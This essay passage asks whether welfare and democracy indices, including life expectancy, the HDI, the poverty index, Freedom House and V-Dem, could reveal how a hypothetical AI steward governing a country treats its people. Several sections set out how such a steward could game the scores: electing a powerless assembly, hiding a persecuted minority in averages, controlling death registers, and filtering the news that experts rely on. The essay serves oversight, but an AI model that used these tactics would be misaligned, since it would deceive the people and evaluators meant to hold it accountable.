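Berdine and colleagues also argue that repression improved the statistics. Doctors could press women with risky pregnancies to have abortions, and Cuba had 72.8 abortions for every 100 births. They calculate that if 5 percent of abortions happened under such pressure, the two corrections together would take 1.46 to 1.79 years off men's life expectancy. The 5 percent is an assumption, and most of the reduction depends on it. There is firmer evidence that screening affects who is born. Over 99 percent of pregnant Cuban women have a scan of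 the fetus's heart, and many end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of serious heart disease. This lowers infant mortality even if every woman decides for herself.

Hardship also seems to have lowered mortality in Cuba, and hardship is not evidence of good government. Few Cubans had cars, which kept road deaths down. During the economic crisis of the early 1990s, food and fuel ran short, people walked and cycled more, and adults lost 5.5 kilograms on average. Manuel Franco and colleagues (2013) found that deaths from diabetes and heart disease then declined, but that the improvement ended as people regained the weight.

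Cuba also spent heavily on health care, at 11.1 percent of GDP, and 0.8 percent of its people were doctors, according to Berdine and colleagues, as quoted by Econlib. They object that a planned economy can put more into one sector than people would choose, leaving less for other things they want. A steward could do the same with far greater resources, and the death rate would not show what people had gone without.

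*The virtues of repression*, a reply to these criticisms, accepts that the Cuban state has consistently violated civil and political rights, but argues that even the corrected figures are excellent by global standards and that the state has kept its promises on health care, education, food and housing. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the record is fictional, because even 11 infant deaths per 1,000 was well below the Latin American average in 2004, and Cuba was a poor country.

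*Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900–1959* shows that between those years Cuba reduced mortality faster than any other Latin American country with data, despite slow growth, high inequality and governments with a reputation for corruption. Some of the good health record that people credit to Fidel Castro's revolution might therefore have happened without it.

*The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality* (Geloso and Bologna Pavlik, 2020) estimates the revolution's effect on infant mortality by comparing Cuba with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that resembled Cuba before the change under study. The paper draws separately on Latin American and rich countries, and examines both 1945–1980 and 1975–2005. Infant mortality rose above its expected path in the first years after the revolution and later came back towards it. On this estimate, the revolution did not produce the long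 decline that its admirers credit to it. The early rise is uncertain, because more careful registration of infant deaths under the new government would also have raised the reported rate.

The dispute has lasted for decades, even though it concerns a small country with human rulers and a measure that seems as simple as any in public health. Critics and defenders could largely agree on the corrected numbers and still disagree about whether the government deserved praise.

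### Why a rise in deaths is stronger evidence than a fall

A fall in mortality is easy to achieve. Global life expectancy has risen by about 0.28 years a year since 1990, so a steward that only maintained this trend would see a rise of almost three years in its first decade. Better medicine, stricter confinement, changes in who is born and manipulated records could all increase that gain.

A sharp rise in deaths appears quickly and has fewer innocent explanations. The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026) reports that global life expectancy fell from 73.4 years in 2019 to 71.5 in 2021. No single government controlled the pandemic that caused that fall. But if deaths rose sharply in a steward's country and not in similar countries, the steward would need to explain the difference.

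Such a rise would be stronger evidence about the steward than its absence. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of occurring in a given decade under a benevolent and able steward, and a 40 percent chance under a careless or incompetent one. If people think the two equally likely at first, a rise would cut the probability that the steward is benevolent and able from 50 to 11 percent, while a decade without one would raise it only to 61 percent. A decade without a rise would be even weaker evidence against a strategic steward.

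Even a government that wants to report good news may find a real deterioration hard to hide. Cuba's health ministry reported that infant mortality rose from 4.0 per 1,000 live births in 2018 to 7.6 in 2021. But China's government hid the scale of the 1958–61 famine from the outside world until the early 1980s, when it released new census and survey data. If an AI steward controls the death registers, people will need an independent count of deaths.

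## Do capability indices show whether everyone is served?

Capability indicators should register what people lose in comfortable confinement, which healthy life years miss.

### What people do and what they could do

Sen calls the things a person does or is "functionings". Robeyns (2014), in *Functionings and capabilities*, notes that being well nourished and being undernourished are both functionings. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, so a person who is fasting and a person who is starving can both be undernourished but have different capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* concludes that an evaluation has to cover both what people achieve and how free they are to achieve it.

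Capabilities also differ from resources. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than a neighbour to get around the same town, so equal incomes can leave the two with unequal opportunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* gives such differences in what people can do with the same goods as a main reason not to assess goods alone.

Almost all official statistics record functionings. A school register shows that a child attends, but not what would happen if the parents preferred to teach the child at home. Statisticians therefore infer capabilities from functionings, which is safest for things that hardly anyone gives up by choice. If 30 percent of a country's children are underweight, for example, choice is not the explanation. Good figures are weaker evidence of capabilities, because full school attendance might mean that every family can afford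 school and wants it, or that the steward punishes absence.

### Nussbaum's list and people who expect little

Sen never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter most, because he wanted public discussion to settle it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities: life of a normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason (planning one's own life), affiliation with others, a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's political and material environment. In her view, a just society brings every citizen up to a minimum level of each, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. A steward that kept its people healthy and amused but confined would fail this standard, because bodily integrity includes moving about freely and control over one's environment includes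 taking part in political choices.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes two main criticisms of the capabilities approach. Alison Jaggar argues that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, and Bernard Williams questions what counts as a capability. Jaggar's concern is serious under an AI steward, which could greatly influence who writes the list of capabilities and who decides whether a minimum has been met.

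Nussbaum and Sen both distrust satisfaction as a measure because people often adjust their wishes to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Sen's best-known example is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. A population that grew up under a steward might likewise report no wish to govern itself, without anyone manipulating its answers.

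A ruler can abuse this argument by dismissing any preference it dislikes as mere adaptation. Nussbaum guards against this by making capabilities the goal and letting each person choose which to exercise. In her view, someone who has a real opportunity to vote but stays at home has not been deprived of anything.

### How the Human Development Index works

The best-known attempt to turn this approach into a number is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) call each of the three resulting indices a proxy for capabilities. They set these limits, or goalposts:

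| Measure | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling a child entering school can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults aged 25 and over | 0 years | 15 years |
| National income per person, adjusted for prices | $100 | $75,000 |

Each measure becomes a number between 0 and 1:

(actual value − lower goalpost) ÷ (upper goalpost − lower goalpost).

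Benin's life expectancy in 2023 was 60.8 years, so its health index was 40.8 ÷ 65, or 0.628. Its education index, the ordinary average of the two schooling numbers, was 0.396. UNDP uses the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount to the income index and an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. Benin's income of $3,806 per person gave an index of 0.550.

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, which means that UNDP multiplies them and takes the cube root:

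(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

An ordinary average would be 0.525. The geometric mean is lower because Benin's education lags behind its health and income, and the gap between the two averages widens as a country's indices become more unequal. Indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62. *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) defends the geometric mean as a preference for balanced development. It lowers the score of a country that has grown rich on natural resources but neglected its schools and clinics. An AI-run economy could plausibly go wrong in the same way.

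UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the global Human Development Index (HDI) rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Apart from the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. Makhana Mornings' *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) reports that India's HDI also rose by 0.001, to 0.700. This took India into the "high human development" category for the first time, but about twelve extra weeks of life expectancy alone would have produced the same rise.

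### Gains and losses above the upper goalposts

Each measure in the HDI has an upper limit, and increases beyond it don't raise the index. Some countries have already passed one of these limits. According to UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei had an income per person of $75,827, a life expectancy of 75.3 years and an HDI of 0.837 in 2023. Kazakhstan had the same HDI with an income of $30,989, mainly because its adults had more schooling. If Brunei's income rose tenfold and nothing else changed, its HDI would still be 0.837. Without the limit, it would be about 0.93.

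If AI makes societies very rich and extends lives, the whole index could stop moving. Suppose that a country's record under a steward looks like this:

| Year of the steward's rule | Life expectancy | Income per person | Expected and average schooling | HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $50,000 | 16 and 12 years | 0.901 |
| 20 | 85 | $75,000 | 18 and 15 years | 1.000 |
| 40 | 120 | $1,000,000 | 18 and 15 years | 1.000 |
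| 60 | 90 | $100,000 | 18 and 15 years | 1.000 |

The HDI does not rise under the steward when people gain 35 years of life between years 20 and 40. Worse, it would stay the same if they lost 30 of those years and nine-tenths of their income.

UNDP deliberately caps the income it counts, reasoning that each extra dollar expands what people can do by less, and that a person may be able to do little more with a million dollars a year than with $75,000. This reasoning doesn't apply to life expectancy, since someone who lives to 100 has 15 more years to do things than someone who dies at 85. UNDP could raise the goalposts, as it has before, but it would then have to recalculate earlier scores to make them comparable with the new ones.

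National income per person also includes money that citizens never receive. If AI firms and the steward kept nine-tenths of a country's income, the HDI would still count that share as if citizens had it.

### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines health with income implies an exchange rate between them. Martin Ravallion, who then directed the World Bank's development research, calculated this rate for the Human Development Index after UNDP adopted the geometric mean in 2010 (*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, 2011). In Zimbabwe, a gain of $0.52 a year in income per person would have outweighed the loss of a year of life expectancy. In the richest countries, it would have taken about $9,000. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

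The formula explains the gap. An extra year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1 ÷ (L − 20), where L is life expectancy. An extra dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1 ÷ (y × ln(y ÷ 100)), where y is income per person and ln is the natural logarithm. Because the HDI multiplies the indices, the two changes balance when a year of life is worth

y × ln(y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20) dollars.

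For Benin this gives about $340, or 9 percent of the average income. As income approaches the lower goalpost, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the dollar value of a year of life. Zimbabwe's income was then just above the lower goalpost. Ravallion warned that a poor country's HDI could rise with slight economic growth even while its health system collapsed.

The HDI's upper goalposts create an even stranger trade-off in a rich country. If life expectancy is 90 and income per person is $60,000, a steward who traded five years of life expectancy for one extra dollar per person would raise the HDI.

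Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that Ravallion had misread the index. The HDI measures what people are able to do, he argues, not how good life is overall. A little money adds a great deal to what very poor people can do and almost nothing to what rich people can do, so the exchange rate should differ enormously between the two groups. He also defends the geometric mean, because under the old ordinary average, a country that had just suffered an HIV epidemic would have had no more reason to improve health than before.

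Ravallion was not persuaded in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010). He agrees that the old average was a mistake but points out that Rodríguez cannot call the exchange rates irrelevant while praising the new formula for changing them. Ravallion preferred an index devised by Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

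Fleurbaey offers UNDP a better defence. He argues that a year of life is worth more to the person living it if they are healthy, educated and not poor, so it is reasonable for an extra year to add less to Zimbabwe's HDI than to Italy's. This would make saving lives in Zimbabwe less urgent only if the aim were to maximise the sum of all countries' HDIs, which Fleurbaey thinks nobody should want. Giving priority to the worse off requires a second step, deciding how much each country's gains should count, and UNDP publishes its scores without that step.

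Under this defence, the HDI still works as a description but is less useful for judging a steward. A steward that ruled several countries and tried to maximise the sum of their scores would have a reason to favour those where people already lived well.

### Unequal lives with the same average

Suppose two people in one society each live 80 years, while in another society one person lives 100 years and the other 60. The average lifespan is 80 in both. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 80 in the first society but √(100 × 60), or about 77.5, in the second.

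The economist Anthony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on such differences. In the version that UNDP uses, it is

A = 1 − (geometric mean ÷ ordinary mean).

For the lives of 100 and 60 years, A is 1 − 77.5 ÷ 80, or about 0.03, which means that inequality cancels about 3 percent of the average. In Atkinson's general formula, a number called ε (epsilon) sets how much inequality matters. If ε is 0, inequality doesn't matter, and the second society scores its average of 80. UNDP's choice is ε = 1, which gives 77.5. With ε = 2 the score is 75, and as ε grows without limit it approaches 60, the shorter life. (The researchers Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham build a similar aversion to inequality into a measure of human power.)

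UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI reduces each of the three indices according to how unequally that dimension is distributed, then combines them. In Nepal in 2023, the reductions were 15.0 percent for lifespans, 39.8 percent for schooling and 31.9 percent for income, which lowered the HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. India's loss for 2025 is about as large, at 30 percent.

A steward could still serve many people badly without lowering this score. The adjusted index combines the level of income from national accounts with inequality measured from household data. If AI firms kept nine-tenths of national income and households shared the rest equally, the inequality measure A would be zero for income, and the country would score as both rich and equal.

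UNDP also acknowledges in its technical notes that the adjustment cannot show whether the same people come last in health, schooling and income, because it measures inequality in each separately, usually from different surveys. Fleurbaey considers disadvantages worse when they fall on the same people than when they are spread over different people.

### Counting people who lack several things at once

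Sabina Alkire and James Foster designed a poverty measure that shows when deprivations overlap in the same household, because all the data on a household must come from the same survey. UNDP uses their method for its Multidimensional Poverty Index, which covers ten deprivations in health, education and living standards, such as an undernourished family member, a child out of school or a home without electricity. The four in health and education have a weight of 1/6 each, and the six in living standards have a weight of 1/18 each. UNDP counts everyone in a household as poor if the household's weighted deprivations add up to at least 1/3.

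The index is H × A, where H is the share of people who are poor and A (a different A from Atkinson's) is the average share of deprivations that poor people suffer. UNDP illustrates it with four imaginary households of 4, 7, 5 and 4 people, whose deprivation scores are 22, 72, 39 and 50 percent. The first household falls below the cutoff, so 16 of the 20 people are poor and H is 0.80. A is 56.3 percent, so the index is 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.450. If the household of seven lost another necessity, H would stay the same but A, and therefore the index, would rise. A steward therefore could not hide worsening deprivation among people who were already poor, or offset it by making the rich richer.

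The cutoff also excludes some hardship from the index. The first household has lost a child and cooks with solid fuel, but neither deprivation counts.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion in 108 countries, or 18.9 percent. More than half of the poor are children. Of the 89 countries with data over time, 33 halved their index in less than 15 years, so an AI steward that did the same would only match what several human governments have done.

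In a rich society the index would soon reach zero and stay there, even if the steward locked people up in homes with clean water and electricity. But Alkire and Foster's method lets people add other deprivations to UNDP's ten, such as having no way to appeal against an official decision or to leave the country, and raise the minimum standards as the society grows richer.

### The average, the worse off and the worst off

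These formulas can't determine how much a steward should care about inequality. Choosing a value for Atkinson's ε is a moral decision, and three well-known standards correspond roughly to setting it at zero, at a moderate value and at infinity.

On the average view, a steward does well if the average person does well. This view is simple and in one sense impartial, because every year of life counts the same, whoever lives it. But it permits terrible treatment of a few people whenever others gain slightly more in total than those few lose. In a country of 100 million, a steward could take 40 years of life from each of 10,000 people to give everyone else two extra days, because the losses would total 400,000 years and the gains about 548,000.

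The "priority view", as the philosopher Derek Parfit named it, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A moderate ε expresses this. In 2009, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a deeper objection than the common complaint that nobody knows the right ε. Suppose a steward is choosing a treatment for one patient. The first option guarantees a life of 78 years, while the second gives an even chance of 60 or 100. The patient prefers the second because it offers two more years on average. With ε = 1, the gamble is worth only 77.5 years, so the steward would refuse it, even though no one else is involved and the refusal protects nobody from unfairness. A defender can answer that the patient will be badly off if the gamble fails, but the steward would still be overruling a reasonable choice that affects only the patient.

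John Rawls judges a society by how its worst-off members fare, a standard known as maximin. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. He reasons that people who did not know their own place in society would want to protect themselves against the worst one. The economist John Harsanyi objected with a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the dose goes to the patient with cancer, however many decades of life the other would lose.

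Rawls replied that he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for medical decisions about individual patients. A steward would make both kinds of decision, so it would need to know where the principle applies. Rawls also ranks equal basic liberties ahead of any economic gain. A steward that raised the lowest incomes by abolishing free speech would therefore violate his theory, even if it passed a maximin test on income.

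People who disagree about these standards could still publish the steward's results for several values of ε. If the steward does well at all of them, the moral dispute doesn't affect the verdict. If it does well only at ε = 0, its success has made people who already had little worse off.

### A persecuted group of one in ten thousand

Suppose a steward rules 100 million people and persecutes 10,000 of them, or 0.01 percent, whose life expectancy drops from 80 to 40 years. The national average falls by 40 × 0.0001, or 0.004 years, which is about a day and a half. The HDI falls by about 0.00002. UNDP publishes the index to three decimal places, so the drop would probably not show.

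A moderate aversion to inequality (ε = 1) hardly helps, since the inequality-adjusted lifespan then falls by two days instead of one and a half. The poverty count rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. A random survey of 20,000 people would include two members of the group on average and have about a 14 percent chance of including none. If the steward had moved the group into camps, a survey of ordinary households would not reach them.

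Maximin would reveal the persecution only if someone measured the persecuted group separately. Comparing the shortest individual lifespans wouldn't work, because some infants die within hours under any ruler. Rawls suggested treating everyone with less than half the median income as the least advantaged group. In a large country that would be millions of people, and the persecution of 10,000 would barely change their average either.

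Disaggregated data (separate figures for parts of the population) would show a 40-year fall in life expectancy if the persecuted group had its own figure. Geographical detail is improving. The 2026 poverty index has estimates for 1,360 regions, and UNDP's *HDRO co-authors cutting-edge research using AI and satellite imagery to estimate HDI* (2026) describes a method for estimating the HDI of small areas from satellite images. But if all 10,000 victims lived in one region of four million people, its life expectancy would fall by only five weeks, and if they were scattered across many regions, regional figures would not reveal them.

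Statistics by ethnicity or religion would reveal some persecutions, though such records can also help a persecutor find people, as the Dutch population registers did under German occupation. A steward might instead target people for something no statistical office records, such as having campaigned to remove the steward. To detect that, independent researchers would need to choose their own categories and trace what happened to the people in them.

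Minimum guarantees are different because they apply to every person, so a single case can show a breach. A society might guarantee that nobody goes without food, loses a child to the state without a hearing, or stays in detention without seeing an independent judge. Checking these guarantees means looking for exceptions through complaints, unannounced inspections and courts that anyone can use. Nussbaum's minimum levels have the same structure.

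Some breaches would occur under any ruler. If one person in a million were wrongfully detained each year, a country of 100 million would have 100 cases, and a report of none would be suspicious. People would have to ask whether the victims got a remedy and what they had in common, because a hundred unrelated mistakes are much weaker evidence against a steward than a hundred detentions of its critics.

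### When the badly off are never born

Suppose nine-tenths of a population can expect to live 80 years and the remaining tenth 50, for an average of 77. If the disadvantaged tenth has no children, the average for the next generation will be 80, although nobody's life has become longer or better.

The problem grows as an index gives more weight to the worst off. In the same example, the geometric mean rises by 3.7 years, from 76.3 to 80, while maximin, which counts only the life expectancy of the worst-off group, rises by 30. The poverty rate would fall too. A steward aiming to improve any of these figures could do so by making it hard for poor or sick people to have children, and its score would improve most under maximin.

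Births can also raise poverty totals. In 2026 the number of people in multidimensional poverty rose by 51.5 million, the first rise since the index began, partly because of population growth, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). Like the global DALY total, this number can rise even if no existing person is worse off.

Publishing each group's birth rate next to the averages would show whether the averages rose under a steward because people's lives improved or because fewer people who would have had hard lives were born. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when someone who would have had a hard but worthwhile life is never born. Anyone who thinks it is will have to look for that loss in the birth rates, because averages cover only people who exist.

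## Can freedom indices built for human governments score rule by an AI?

The Human Development Index and the poverty index don't cover speech, courts or elections. Researchers have scored countries on these three things for decades, and people judging an AI steward would probably look at those scores early on. But researchers wrote the questions behind the scores assuming that the rulers are human.

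### How Freedom House and V-Dem score countries

Freedom House (2026), an American organisation that promotes democracy, scores 195 countries and 13 territories each year in *Freedom in the World*. Its analysts give each one 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions. Ten questions, worth up to 40 points in total, concern political rights, such as whether the head of government won a fair election. The other fifteen, worth up to 60, concern civil liberties, such as whether courts are independent and whether people can change jobs or move house. A country can also lose up to 4 points if its government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a region.

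For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted scores from news articles, academic work, reports by campaign groups and their own contacts, then defended them at meetings with staff and 28 advisers. Analysts start from the previous year's score and usually change it only if a particular event justifies it, which makes slow changes easier to miss.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks more people narrower questions. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-Dem Methodology v16* that the project aims for at least five experts per question in each country, three of whom should normally be citizens or permanent residents. The experts, most of them academics, choose among answers described in words and state how confident they are.

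One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really", so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, and adjusts for both instead of simply averaging the answers. To improve these estimates, some experts rate a second country and many rate short descriptions of imaginary ones. If an expert rates the same imaginary country more harshly than others do, the model can treat that expert as strict. The model also produces an uncertainty range for each score. V-Dem strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer experts.

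### An unelected steward that respects every civil liberty

Suppose an AI steward governs a country without having won an election. Newspapers criticise it freely, defendants get fair trials, and people travel and worship as they like. The country earns all 60 points for civil liberties.

Freedom House converts each of the two totals into a rating from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), then averages the ratings to assign a status. A country is Free if the average is 2.5 or less, Partly Free if it is between 3 and 5, and Not Free if it is higher. *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016) gives the conversion tables, and Freedom House's *FAQ* confirms that the formula has not changed since. Full marks for civil liberties give a rating of 1, and 0 to 5 points for political rights give a 7. The average is 4, so the steward's country would be Partly Free even with no points for political rights.

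The steward would probably get some points for political rights, because those questions also cover corruption and openness. The table shows scores for two versions of the country, one with no elections and one that freely elects a national assembly with no power over the steward. Both scores assume that analysts give full marks wherever an unelected ruler could plausibly earn them.

| Political rights question | No elections | Powerless assembly |
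|---|---|---|
| Is the head of government freely elected? | 0 | 0 |
| Is the legislature freely elected? | 0 | 4 |
| Are the electoral laws fair? | 0 | 4 |
| Can people form parties? | 4 | 4 |
| Can the opposition gain power through elections? | 0 | 0 |
| Are political choices free from domination by unaccountable forces? | 0 | 0 |
| Do all groups have full political rights? | 0 | 4 |
| Do elected officials decide policy? | 0 | 0 |
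| Are there strong safeguards against corruption? | 4 | 4 |
| Is the government open? | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **24** |
| Political rights rating | 5 | 3 |
| Average with civil liberties rating of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Status | Partly Free | Free |

With the powerless assembly, the country would also meet Freedom House's minimum standards for an "electoral democracy": at least 7 points for the electoral process, 20 for political rights and 30 for civil liberties. Its total of 84 out of 100 would be higher than the United States' 81 in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

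Real analysts might be less generous, but if they gave 2 points instead of 4 on each of the three questions where the assembly raises the score, political rights would still total 18 and the country would still be Free. Freedom House asks separately whether the legislature is fairly elected and whether elected officials decide policy, so an assembly's lack of power need not lower its marks for fair elections. The closest real example may be Monaco, which Freedom House has long rated Free although a hereditary prince appoints the head of government. But Monaco's elected council can at least reject laws and budgets.

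The Human Freedom Index, which the libertarian Cato Institute publishes with Canada's Fraser Institute, would score an AI steward even more favorably. It measures personal and economic freedom but leaves out electoral rights, so the steward would lose no points for being unelected.

### How one formal vote could more than double a V-Dem score

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). Half of the index is their product and half is a weighted average:

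½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4).

The product treats every component as necessary. Universal suffrage means little, for example, if the government bans opposition candidates. The average lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. Coppedge and colleagues justify this with the example of Liechtenstein before 2003, where the executive was unelected but people could organise and speak freely, and so could feel they lived in a fairly democratic country.

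If the steward is unelected and everything else is perfect, E is 0 and so is the product. The weighted average is 7/8, which makes the index 0.4375. Countries tend to count as minimal electoral democracies from about 0.5, so the steward's country falls just short. Without any elections, C is also 0 and the index is at most 0.3125. It would probably be lower, because V-Dem (2026) lists multiparty elections as an indicator of freedom of association.

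E is also the easiest component to satisfy without giving up power. Our World in Data's *Elected officials index* (2026) reproduces V-Dem's definition, which counts a chief executive as elected if a popularly elected legislature approves the appointment, even if the legislature cannot later dismiss the executive. If the powerless assembly votes once to approve the steward, E rises from 0 to 1 and the whole index rises from 0.4375 to 1. Only 0.0625 of that gain comes from the weighted average. The rest comes from the product, which V-Dem included to penalise countries for their weakest component.

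V-Dem warns that the elected officials component is mainly useful for building larger indices and is not necessarily important by itself. Its experts might also refuse to count an AI as a chief executive, but the steward could then let the assembly choose a human prime minister who did whatever the AI advised. The steward would find it harder to score well on V-Dem's separate Liberal Democracy Index, because that index also covers whether the legislature questions and investigates the executive and whether the executive obeys the courts.

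### Which questions would still be useful?

Questions about how the authorities treat people apply to an AI steward with little change. Whoever is in charge, investigators can ask whether police torture suspects, whether critics can publish, whether people can leave the country and whether defendants have independent lawyers. A few questions need new wording. In its guidance on free speech, for example, Freedom House asks whether the government employs people to watch the public and report anti-government conversations. A steward with a microphone in every home could monitor conversations without employing anyone.

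An unelected steward fails other questions by definition, including Freedom House's question about whether the head of government was elected. The zero is accurate, but a benevolent steward and a cruel one would both get it. It also reflects Freedom House's assumption that liberal democracies are best at securing freedom. Coppedge and colleagues, similarly, would not call a country without elections democratic in any sense. A supporter of handover can fairly object that the design of these indices partly settles the question before anyone examines how the steward governs.

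The most misleading questions are those that a steward could satisfy with institutions that have no effect. For example, it could hold fair elections to a powerless assembly. Freedom House asks whether citizens have a meaningful opportunity to comment on and influence policy. A steward could read and answer 100 million public comments without changing any policy, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether any of them had mattered. A steward could also have a perfect record of obeying the courts if the judges relied on it for legal research and never ruled against it.

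Freedom House has two safeguards against this. It asks whether elected officials really determine policy and whether unaccountable bodies dominate political life. But these questions are worth only 8 of the 100 points.

### Do the experts exaggerate democratic decline?

The Freedom House and V-Dem indices both depend heavily on judgement, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust it. Freedom House reports that 54 countries became less free in 2025 and 35 became freer, the twentieth consecutive year in which declines outnumbered gains. V-Dem estimates that 74 percent of the world's people now live in autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders.

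In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such findings with facts that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they keep reading that democracy is in crisis. Or leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that objective measures miss. Little and Meng could not rule this out, but argued that the existing evidence didn't establish it.

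V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that the objective measures cover too little of what democracy involves. A government can take over the main television stations and then win an honestly counted election, and the result won't reveal the takeover. They also doubted that growing pessimism among experts could explain the decline. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether experts' age, sex, education and opinions predict their ratings. The only consistent pattern they found was that experts judged their own countries more harshly. This suggests that differences between experts do little to bias the ratings, but the test would not detect a change of mood that affected all of them.

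In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss pointed out that organisations that report on torture and political killings, such as Amnesty International, now look harder for abuses than they did in the 1970s and classify more acts as abuse. A government can therefore receive a worse report without behaving any worse. Using a statistical model that allowed for these rising standards, Fariss found that respect for human rights had improved even though the unadjusted scores looked flat. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov later objected that the improvement depended largely on including data about mass killings.

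Under a steward, standards could become stricter or looser. If investigators became stricter, a steward's scores would fall every decade even if its behaviour never changed. But if a generation grew up expecting no say in government, its experts might give high scores to conditions their grandparents would have called repressive.

The dispute also shows how hard it would be to choose between counts and expert judgments. Changes in experts' mood can't affect a count of imprisoned journalists, but a strategic steward could easily keep that count at zero. Experts might notice subtler pressure on journalists, if they could find out about it.

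### What would the experts know?

Coppedge and colleagues are fairly confident that experts can find out what they need. They argue that a secretive government may hide what its economy produces but can't hide whether it held an election, and that unfair features of the election are hard to conceal completely. Residents, scholars and foreign reporters all have reasons to follow what happens.

This argument is weaker if a steward runs the search engines, news feeds and translation services those people use to learn about events beyond their own town. V-Dem's statistical model finds bias mainly by comparing experts with each other, so it is unlikely to correct an error they all share. Suppose each of five experts has a 30 percent chance of missing a quiet campaign against the steward's critics. If they get their information independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2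 percent. If they all depend on the same filtered news, it could be close to 30 percent. The experts would then agree, and V-Dem might report a wrong score with a narrow range of uncertainty.

An expert's ratings of imaginary countries can show whether the expert has become more lenient, but not whether the expert has been misled about the real country. Comparisons with other countries would help less as the steward's rule spread. If the steward governed the whole world, experts could compare its rule only with the past.

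V-Dem also tries to avoid experts whom powerful actors could threaten or bribe, and it keeps experts' names secret for their safety. If a steward controlled most people's income and communications, V-Dem might not find five independent experts in the country or manage to hide their names from the steward. Experts could still learn a lot by travelling, interviewing people face to face and keeping records that the steward never handled. Their scores would be far more reliable if the steward had no influence over where they went.

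### Are people free under a kind master?

Even if the experts had good information and the steward deserved its perfect score for civil liberties, its people might still not be free according to the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory.

Pettit is the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave whose master never gives an order is therefore unfree, because the master could give one at any moment. Laws also restrict people, but they need not dominate anyone if citizens can effectively contest them.

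Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligent AI. He compares people under a benevolent AI to the pets of a kind owner, who may run around the house only as long as the owner lets them. He argues that even if the AI asked people what they wanted and listened to their reasons before acting, they would not be free unless they could stop it when its own reasons failed to convince them. A superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to stop it.

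Sparrow argues that people would not be free under an AI that could harm them if it wanted to, even if it were guaranteed never to want to. To preserve human freedom, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against people's interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and adds that fixing its motives permanently would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

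If Pettit and Sparrow are right, a record of non-interference cannot show that people are free. Two countries could have identical records for fifty years, although only one could have dismissed its steward. In Freedom House's index, any difference between their scores would come mainly from the political rights questions. On the republican view, the steward deserves its zeros on those questions, and the index should not let good treatment make up for them. Because it does, a country with no political rights at all can be rated Partly Free. The powerless assembly raises the score further without reducing the steward's power over people.

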